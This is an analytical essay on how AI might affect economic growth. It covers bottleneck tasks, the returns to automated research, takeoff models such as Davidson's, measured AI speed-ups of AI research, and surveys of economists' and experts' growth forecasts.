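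The formula treats capability and adoption as separate, but each affects the other. Companies may adopt better models faster, which would make the slow-adoption case less likely. If people instead use better models only for the work they already do with AI, the adoption share falls and the formula gives the same gain as before. Low adoption could also mean that companies use AI only where it helps most, and then the gain per task would be higher than average.

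### Limits of the model

Korinek and colleagues present their scenarios as illustrations and don't attach probabilities to them. They leave out robotics, so in the scenarios physical work is no easier to automate in 2030 than in 2026. This is mainly why the scenarios end in 2030. Rapid progress in robots would make the gains larger than in any of them.

The model also excludes any fall in demand. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* gives the example of people who lose their jobs to AI, spend less and cause layoffs elsewhere. This omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent and workers' total income is barely higher than without AI. Owners of capital receive almost all of the extra income. If they didn't spend or invest enough of it, output would be lower than the model's figures. Spending on data centres could raise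 demand, but the model excludes that too.

Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more a thought experiment than a scenario. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In every scenario, this speed-up adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030.

The calculation stops at 2030, and its 15.4 per cent growth rate is for a single year, when AI is spreading fastest. The model has no mechanism for sustaining that rate. If AI eventually did all cognitive work with the same gain of 0.80, the formula would give a total TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.624 × 1 × 0.80 = 0.30. Nearly half of that gain would have come by 2030, so growth would have to slow within a few years unless the gain per task kept rising, robots took over physical work or research sped up.

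### Bottleneck tasks

Hulten's theorem is a poor guide when AI makes a task almost free. The gain in output then depends on how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. At an elasticity of 0.5, a task that becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to others is used only about 5 per cent more relative to them. Its share of spending therefore falls, and the share spent on tasks that AI can't do grows. Growth economists call these *bottleneck tasks* or weak links.

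A simplified economy with no machines, only workers, shows the effect. It has two equally important kinds of task, such as designing buildings and constructing them. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Output = 2 / (1/design + 1/construction)

Suppose 100 workers are split evenly between design and construction, and each does one unit of work. Output is 2 / (1/50 + 1/50) = 50. Now AI makes design free and unlimited, so the design term in the formula falls from 1/50 to zero. If everyone stays in the same job, output doubles to 2 / (1/50) = 100. Construction still limits output, but better designs make each builder more productive. If the 50 designers then become builders, construction doubles and output reaches 2 / (1/100) = 200.

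Making half of all tasks free therefore doubles output at first and quadruples it once workers have moved to the remaining tasks. Whether growth jumps depends on how long the economy takes to reach that ceiling. Quadrupling output takes annual growth of about 15 per cent over ten years, or 4.7 per cent over thirty.

| Elasticity | Output if workers stay put | Output once workers move | Yearly growth if this takes 10 years | Yearly growth if this takes 30 years |
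|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 times | 2 times | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 10.4% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times | 32% | 9.7% |

Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Published estimates range from below one to above it, so the evidence doesn't narrow the value down much. At an elasticity of one or more, an unlimited supply of even one task would make output infinite, which suggests that the elasticity across all essential tasks is below one.

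Assuming that workers stay in their current jobs can make bottlenecks look more restrictive than they would eventually be. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth. They hold everything else fixed, including the number of people doing other work. If the displaced workers, half of the workforce in this example, moved to the remaining jobs, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 per cent, even with no new equipment.

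Such moves take time, since a software engineer can't become an electrician in a month, and some people would never make the change. When unemployed office, sales and professional workers find a job in normal times, only 19 per cent find one outside cognitive occupations. The larger figure is therefore a better guide to the long run, and the smaller one to the first few years.

### Bottlenecks in a model of growth

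Jones and Tonetti also studied how automation has affected growth since 1950. In their account, a company hands a task to a machine at about the point where the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself gains very little. The benefit comes later, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, TFP growth in those businesses up to 2023 would have been at least 87 per cent lower, even if existing machines had kept improving at the same rate.

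The estimate depends on a measurement that the paper itself calls "heroic". ChatGPT listed the essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far each one had been automated over the decades. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the paper's minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The general mechanism is plausible, but we shouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

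They then projected growth in two cases. In one, machines continue to improve as they have across American business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Like business in general | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement, compared with workers' | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Growth at the start of the simulation, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
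| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| When growth becomes explosive | Not for at least 75 years | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, the equations give infinite income before 2060, which means the model is no longer usable. The simulation also begins with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020, well above the US average since then, so its dates are probably too early even if the rest is right.

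Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people always have to do 5 per cent of tasks, such as looking after a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten class, automating the other 95 per cent multiplies output by about 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slower case, growth in these two futures would be indistinguishable for about 75 years.

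In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will speed up substantially only after the vast majority of bottlenecks have gone. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that Jones concludes this while accepting that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks different views about bottlenecks explain most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers.

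But over the next few years the strength of the bottlenecks matters much less than the speed of automation. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the TFP gain only from 0.122 to 0.115, leaving aside the small contribution from research. Jones co-wrote both papers, yet growth is 15 per cent in 2030 in one and 2.5 per cent in 2075 in the other. The main difference is how quickly machines take over people's work.

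| Case | Share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute, modest | 0.4% |
| Jones and Tonetti, like business in general | 1.7% |
| Anthropic Institute, substantial | 2.4% |
| Jones and Tonetti, like the computer industry | 4% |
| Anthropic Institute, extreme | 8.6% |

The Anthropic Institute rows are averages from mid-2026 to 2030, calculated from the scenarios' inputs. They include only tasks that AI automates, before accounting for any new tasks for people. Jones and Tonetti's rates are starting values and cover every kind of automation.

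Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about the speed of automation. The post gives growth in their fastest case as 13 per cent by 2040, apparently from a later version of the paper, and predicts at least 30 per cent because it expects automation to happen sooner than they assume. Measuring the elasticity more precisely would not settle this disagreement. At 1.7 per cent a year, machines would take over half of the work people do now in about 40 years, and at 8.6 per cent they would do so in eight.

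## Testing whether automated research would make growth jump

The gains in the previous section are one-off. Once AI has taken over the tasks it can do, growth falls back unless something keeps raising productivity. Research is the main candidate because AI could help produce better AI and better technology, which would then do more research. This *research feedback* makes growth jump only if each round of improvement brings the next one sooner, and a fairly simple test can check whether it does.

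### Why some people expect a jump

Robin Hanson described the history of world output as a series of *growth modes*, long periods of roughly steady growth, each far faster than the one before. Output doubled about every 225,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became about 250 times faster with the shift to farming and 60 times faster with the shift to industry. After another jump of similar size, output would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause of such a jump.

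Two transitions are too few to establish a pattern, and estimates of Stone Age output are mostly guesswork. The single accelerating curve described earlier fits much of the same history, and a feedback loop can explain it. More ideas produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes the loop that Tom Davidson thinks could replace it, in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. In 2021, Davidson put the chance of AI arriving in time to produce 30 per cent yearly growth by 2100 at 30 per cent or more. If it did, he gave at least a one in three chance that growth would reach that rate, which makes the overall chance about 10 per cent.

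Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI were more confident in a 2023 review. Their main argument is that AI able to replace people would turn labour into something investors can accumulate. Today, a company can buy a second machine but may have nobody to run it, so extra machines add less and less. If it could also buy an AI to run it, doubling both machines and AI workers would double output. Any better technology the larger economy produced would raise output further.

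How fast this makes the economy grow depends on what the machines cost. Suppose fully automated machines that produce $100 of goods a year cost $350, and their owners reinvest $35 of each $100. The stock of machines grows by 10 per cent a year, minus perhaps 5 per cent for wear, so output grows by 5 per cent. If the machines cost only $100, reinvesting the same share makes output grow by 30 per cent. For growth to jump, AI therefore has to replace workers cheaply, which is harder than replacing them at all.

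Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive and gave about even odds that widespread automation would lead to growth roughly ten times the modern rate this century. They also wrote that high confidence in such a jump was unwarranted.

### The research feedback condition

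Economists often describe research with the equation

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and R is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ shows how existing technology affects new discoveries. It is higher when better tools make research easier and lower when the easy ideas have already been found.

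Now suppose AI does all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to the technology. Replacing R with A gives dA/dt = A^(λ+φ), so the growth rate of technology is A^(λ+φ−1). It rises as technology improves if λ + φ is greater than one. As long as φ is below one, this is the same as

λ / (1 − φ) > 1

The ratio on the left is the *returns to research*, or r. Two examples show its effect when λ = 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

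| | φ = 0.5, so r = 2 | φ = −0.5, so r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of technology | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |

In the first case, all the doublings, including the first, take a total of 41 months, after which the equation gives infinite technology. In reality, some limit that the equation leaves out would stop the process. In the second case, progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research. A prediction that AI will automate research is therefore not enough on its own to expect a jump in growth.

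Forecasters can estimate r from the period when people did the research. If technology grows at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that effort had grown much faster than its results. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years, for instance, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

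From this work, Korinek and colleagues derive an economy-wide r of about 0.35, which means that a permanent 10 per cent increase in research effort would eventually raise the level of technology by about 3.4 per cent. With returns that low, research feedback alone fades out.

### How accumulating capital changes the result

Better technology also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy builds more equipment and pays for more research. If TFP rises by 1 per cent, output rises by 1 per cent at first. Investors then build more capital until it has grown as much as output, which takes the total gain to 1/(1 − *a*) per cent, where *a* is capital's share of income. If research effort grows in line with output, the strength of the whole loop is

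r / (1 − *a*)

Bloom and colleagues' estimate, measured in TFP, gives an r of 1/3.1, or about 0.32. With this r, the result depends on how much of the economy's work machines do.

| Capital's share of income, including AI | Strength of the loop | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (about today's level) | 0.54 | Settles down |
| 55% (the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario in 2030) | 0.72 | Settles down |
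| 70% | 1.08 | Keeps speeding up |
| 90% | 3.2 | Keeps speeding up |

Growth could speed up if capital's share of income exceeded about 68 per cent, even with ideas getting harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate. Machines would have to do most of the work in the economy, not just most of the research. This calculation assumes that capital's share stays constant as capital accumulates. If people still do bottleneck tasks, their share of income would tend to recover, which would weaken the feedback loop. The loop is also slow because it involves building factories and power stations.

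### The disputed returns to AI software

AI developers can use better software for research almost immediately, on the chips they already have. Many researchers therefore focus on a *software intelligence explosion*, a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress without extra hardware or human researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above one.

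Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares the main estimates.

| What the estimate covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several areas of software (Forethought) | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision, two estimates | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4 to 3.6 and 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
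| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All of these are well above the economy-wide figure, but most of the ranges include values below one. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how fast their algorithms are improving, and published estimates run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. With research staff growing about 2.4-fold a year, the lowest estimate implies an r of 0.5 and the highest implies 2.7, so whether r is above one can depend entirely on which estimate is used.

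The other problem is that the staff also had far more computing power for experiments each year. If that extra computing power produced much of the progress, estimates that credit it all to the researchers are too high. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count both inputs, assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency each tripled every year, and get an r of exactly one.

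### Davidson's model of takeoff

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) is the best-known attempt to include research feedback in a forecast. It extends Cotra's model, in which developers reach human-level AI when they have enough effective compute. Davidson added AI systems that speed up research on chips and algorithms while they can still do only some tasks. He then estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

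Davidson's best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. That increase would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold. He expected growth between those rates, because investors would spend more and AI would do part of the research. Progress would be about 1.3 times as fast if AI had automated 20 per cent of the cognitive work in AI research, and about 1.8 times as fast at 40 per cent. In the model's simulations, AI's help with research shortens the transition by a factor of about 2.5.

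Assuming AI reaches human level by 2100, Davidson gave a 25 per cent chance that the transition takes less than one year, a 50 per cent chance of less than three years and an 80 per cent chance of less than ten. He gave a 15 per cent chance that it takes less than a year even if progress is completely continuous, without a sudden breakthrough.

The 10,000-fold gap is the weakest input. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', which suggests that a fairly small increase in size could make a system with limited uses general. But machines have taken over most of the work people did in 1700 and are still far from able to do all of today's. AI could likewise do 20 per cent of tasks by relying on strengths, such as memory, that are little help with the rest.

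Davidson tentatively expected AI's economic effects to take longer than the improvement in its capabilities. He guessed that if AI does what people intend, it would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20 per cent of economic tasks to doing more than 95 per cent. He expected the usual delays in adoption, resistance from workers, and caution about handing over decisions to AI.

The model originally put full automation at about 2040. In the 2025 re-run, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, which moves the date to 2034. The re-run also assumes that models from late 2024 could already do 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, and the two changes together move the central date to about 2028. The average across its scenarios is 2030. The 2.5 per cent is a guess from a range of 1 to 10 per cent, so the central date is much less certain than the growth figures behind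 it.

### Feedback between sectors

A research field that would slow down on its own can speed up if other fields help it. Better software can design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers, who write better software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the condition under which a whole network of such fields speeds up.

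Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software makes software research 0.6 per cent faster and chip research 0.5 per cent faster, while a 1 per cent improvement in chips makes chip research 0.6 per cent faster and software research 0.5 per cent faster. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, because each 1 per cent improvement would have to speed up the field's own research by more than 1 per cent. But if both fields improve by 1 per cent, research in each becomes 1.1 per cent faster, so growth keeps speeding up.

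Davidson and colleagues add the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, they automate software research completely and other sectors by only 5 per cent, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that AI can't do yet don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, and the simulation assumes fully automated software research from the start rather than predicting it.

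### Two tests from autumn 2026

Cunningham and colleagues restate the feedback condition in terms a company could measure, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is one, that gain has to roughly double research productivity for the next doubling to take no longer than the last, which means an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

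The actual gain looks smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That figure is probably too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point, compounded.

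But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If productivity went from twice to four times its original level over the last four points, the gain would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which help produce everything else. AI could become superhuman at optimising code while remaining mediocre at running a warehouse. AI research would then speed up without a similar effect on the economy. A narrow acceleration may also run out. If a piece of software already uses chips at 50 per cent of their maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed.

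Tadepalli starts from a different weakness in the usual equation. It lets enough mediocre researchers replace any brilliant one, so some number of first-year students would match the person who led the development of the first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to improve in two ways. It has to become capable of more research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow the research. It also has to become more efficient, or a fixed stock of chips will run too few AI researchers. An explosion requires returns above one for both kinds of improvement.

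The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both values exceed one in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns that this share isn't the probability of an explosion. It depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

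The capability figure seems too high. It comes from METR's time horizons and implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work still left to people. The horizon doubled about 5.3 times between early 2025 and November 2026. If every doubling had this effect, AI could now do more than 99 per cent of the research that it couldn't do in early 2025. That is hard to reconcile with what AI companies report about their own work, although METR's tasks are tidier than most research. A lower figure would make the capability condition harder to meet.

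### How *AI 2027* gets from coding to research

*AI 2027* tells a detailed story about the same feedback. A fictional company first automates coding, which is easy to check and produces plenty of training data. By March 2027 it runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best programmer, each working 30 times as fast as a person. This speeds up its algorithmic progress only fourfold, because people still choose the experiments and the experiments still need computing power.

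The company then uses its automated programmers to build training environments for the skills AI still lacks, such as judging which ideas are worth testing and coordinating large projects. Once AI has those skills, it can do the whole research job. By September, 300,000 copies of the AI think at 50 times human speed and make a year of progress every week. The economy changes later, after the AI becomes superintelligent and begins designing robots and factories.

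The crucial step is from coding to research judgement. Programmers can check whether code runs, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. If training environments can't teach that judgement, the company stays at roughly the fourfold stage, which would still be very fast progress by present standards.

### Why the Anthropic Institute's model shows so little research feedback

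In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 per cent in 2030, yet the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research in any year, so research spending rises by about a third, in line with GDP. With an r of 0.35, this would raise the stock of ideas by 10 per cent, but only over decades.

This model omits the feedback from research to AI itself. New ideas make people more productive but never make AI better or let it do more tasks, because those improvements follow paths that Korinek and colleagues set in advance. In the work of Davidson and colleagues, better AI directly adds to the number and quality of AI researchers. The difference is large. If AI became 2.5 times as efficient each year, a fixed stock of chips could run about 25 times as many AI researchers after three and a half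 years.

Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, and they are consistent with each other. The Anthropic Institute's paper calls its research effect a likely lower bound and says that the assumed gain per task already includes any gains from AI improving itself. Adding a separate boost for AI improving AI to the extreme scenario would count the same progress twice, because that scenario already assumes rapid progress in AI. The boost belongs in a scenario where AI would otherwise improve at its normal rate.

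### Computing power, waiting times and physical trials

Automated researchers would still need computing power for their experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this could prevent a software explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might find ways to do this more reliably. We can't tell from the available data whether small experiments would be enough. Tadepalli's figure of 49 per cent doesn't account for this limit.

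Research also takes time. A training run can last three months or more, however many researchers are available. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly objects that the standard model assumes more researchers always means faster progress. The usual reply is that AI researchers can work faster as well as in greater numbers, and that developers can keep improving an existing model with further training instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far this can go.

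r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, because an r above one means that research capacity grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. But r could fall as the easy improvements run out, and the estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research.

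Physical trials are a bigger obstacle to a jump in GDP than to faster AI progress. Suppose a new drug takes one year to design and seven years to test. If AI designs it instantly, the drug arrives after seven years instead of eight, which is only 14 per cent faster. AI could do more by choosing better drugs. If 20 per cent of candidates pass their trials instead of 10, the same laboratories and patients produce twice as many medicines. This is a large one-off gain, but growth would keep accelerating only if success rates or the number of trials kept rising.

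Given these objections, a jump in AI progress is considerably more likely than a jump in economic growth, at least at first. AI developers can test most of their ideas on a computer, which farmers, doctors and builders can't do.

### How much AI speeds up AI research so far

The best experiments are out of date, and the recent evidence comes mostly from people's estimates of their own productivity.

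| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's trial with experienced programmers, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| METR's follow-up, programmers from the first trial | Tasks took 18% less time (range: 38% less to 9% more) |
| METR's follow-up, new participants | Tasks took 4% less time (range: 15% less to 9% more) |
| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive, by their own estimate |
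| Anthropic's staff, spring 2026 | About 4 times as productive, by their own estimate |
| Code that Anthropic's engineers added per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as much |

The follow-up trial probably understates the benefit. In February, METR (2026) called its own estimate a bad proxy for the real effect because some programmers avoided tasks they would have to do without AI, and one never completed any of those tasks. Others had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

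Surveys have the opposite problem. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, which can differ from how much faster they worked. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but they would never have spent a week on it. METR (2026) also reviewed the staff survey in an Anthropic risk report and found the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

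The amount of code is also a poor measure of research. If programmers spend half their time writing code and the other half on work that code can't replace, making the coding instant at most doubles their useful output. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, discusses an eightfold rise in code under assumptions like these. Either AI has also sped up much of the other work, or much of the extra code is for things nobody would have bothered to build before, including tests of ideas that turn out to be bad.

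Companies are clearly handing more of the work to AI, however. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. That is roughly in line with the 2025 re-run of Davidson's model, in which AI could do at least 20 per cent of AI research by the end of 2026, though the two measures differ. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing power that goes to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI wouldn't use that much computing power on something it considered useless, but the figure doesn't measure how much AI contributes to discoveries.

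The most direct estimate is still the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic in October. At that rate, four years of progress would take a little under two and a half years. This is a good reason to expect human-level models sooner, but a single speed-up doesn't show that the feedback loop is self-sustaining. To show that, the speed-up would have to keep growing while computing power and staff stayed the same, and no AI company has held either constant.

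## Combining a capability forecast with a growth forecast

To combine the two forecasts, a forecaster describes a few scenarios for how capable AI will be by a certain year and gives each a probability, so that they add up to 100 per cent. The forecaster then estimates growth in each scenario as if it had happened. With three scenarios, the average is

Expected growth = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃

where each p is a scenario's probability and each g is the growth rate in it. Separating the two questions helps to avoid counting the same doubt twice. Someone who expects companies to adopt AI slowly should lower the growth rates, but not the probability that capable AI will exist.

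### A survey that asked both questions

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. It described three scenarios for 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
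|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI does half the jobs that take a person a day | AI does almost all the jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelancers |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–29 | 2.0% a year | 2.6% a year | 3.3% a year |

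The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not companies use it. The rapid scenario includes capable robots, so human-level language models alone wouldn't be enough to produce it.

| Median growth forecast | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
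| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median forecast in every group falls well short of a jump in growth, even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

### Changing one input at a time

The economists' figures give

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

which matches their overall forecast of 2.5 per cent. The match needn't be exact, because the probabilities are averages across economists and the growth rates are medians.

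The next table varies the probability of the rapid scenario, its growth rate, or both. As the rapid scenario becomes more likely, the other two scenarios become proportionally less likely.

| Chance of the rapid scenario | Growth if it happens | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 28% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 14% | 8% | 3.1% |
| 14% | 15% | 4.1% |
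| 14% | 30% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 15% | 8.7% |

With the economists' growth rates, raising the probability of the rapid scenario to 100 per cent adds less than a percentage point to expected growth. Keeping their 14 per cent probability but assuming 15 per cent growth in that scenario adds more.

A later survey supports this. Members of the LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities in February 2026, but Karger and colleagues found that the panel's economic forecasts differed little from those in the main survey. AI has advanced a lot since then, so 14 per cent is probably too low now, but raising it wouldn't change the economists' growth forecast much.

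The 8 per cent row shows why the period matters. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth averages about 8 per cent over the survey's five years and reaches 15.4 per cent only in the final year. Growth in their substantial scenario averages about 3.6 per cent, close to the growth the economists expect if AI progresses rapidly.

### Why the spread matters

Suppose a forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance and expects growth of 15 per cent if it happens and about 2.3 per cent otherwise. The probability-weighted average is 4.1 per cent, but the forecaster doesn't expect growth near that rate in either case. A government that borrowed on the assumption of 4.1 per cent growth would most likely get about 2.3 per cent and be short of money.

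The median has the opposite problem, because it would be about 2.3 per cent whether the rapid scenario brought 5 per cent growth or 50. A group's median can therefore look ordinary even if its members take a jump in growth seriously.

Compounding makes the unlikely fast-growth scenario matter more over time. If output is 100 today, ten years of growth at 2.3 per cent takes it to 126, and ten years at 15 per cent takes it to 405. The probability-weighted average is 165, equivalent to growth of 5.1 per cent a year, whereas the weighted average of the two growth rates is only 4.1 per cent. Anyone forecasting the size of the economy should therefore average the levels of output instead of the growth rates.

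The economists were also very uncertain about growth within the rapid scenario. For 2045–49, their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts were 1 and 7 per cent. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' distributions, the chance of growth above 8.4 per cent in that scenario was one in ten. The scenario itself has a 14 per cent chance, so the chance that it happens and growth exceeds 8.4 per cent is about 1.4 per cent.

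### Why the economists expect so little

The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, adds that some doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs.

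The economists' other answers suggest how productive they expect AI to be. They expected people to use generative AI in 8 per cent of work hours by 2030 in the slow scenario and 24.2 per cent in the rapid one. They forecast labour productivity growth of 2.0 and 3.2 per cent a year respectively, which would make output per hour 6 per cent higher after five years in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Dividing that by the extra 16.2 per cent of hours implies that each additional hour with AI is about 37 per cent more productive. That seems low for AI that outperforms people at most tasks, especially as some of it would work without anyone's help.

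Slow adoption explains the 2030 forecast better than it explains the 2050 one. By the late 2040s, companies would have had more than fifteen years to use AI that surpassed people in most work. Growth of 3.5 per cent could still be right if the economy had boomed in the 2030s and then slowed, but the survey didn't ask about those years. Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have relied too much on past growth, because the survey displayed it prominently beside the questions.

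### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

The economist Tom Cunningham lists forecasts of AI's effect on growth from economists, banks and research groups in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). They include estimates from Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and Goldman Sachs, a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and growth. Cunningham thinks people disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve.

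| Forecast | Effect on yearly growth | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Adds 0.07 points | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton | Adds 0.15 points | Affects 10% of GDP now, perhaps 15% within two decades |
| Goldman Sachs | Adds 1.5 points | Could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh | Growth reaches about 18% | Can do all work within 20 years |
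| GATE | Growth reaches 30% by 2035 | Automates most tasks within two decades |

The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because some measure productivity and others total output. But the forecasts with the highest growth also assume the most capable AI. This fits Cunningham's conclusion, quoted by Karger and colleagues, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

Using their own survey, Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios and split the *variance* of the economists' growth forecasts, a measure of spread based on squared distances from the average, into four parts.

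| Source of the spread in forecasts for 2025–29 | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% |

Most of the spread is individual uncertainty. Of the part that is disagreement, about 98 per cent concerns growth within a scenario.

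The economists disagreed about how likely the rapid scenario was. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. But they expected the scenario to raise growth by about one percentage point, so raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 per cent adds only 0.13 points to expected growth.

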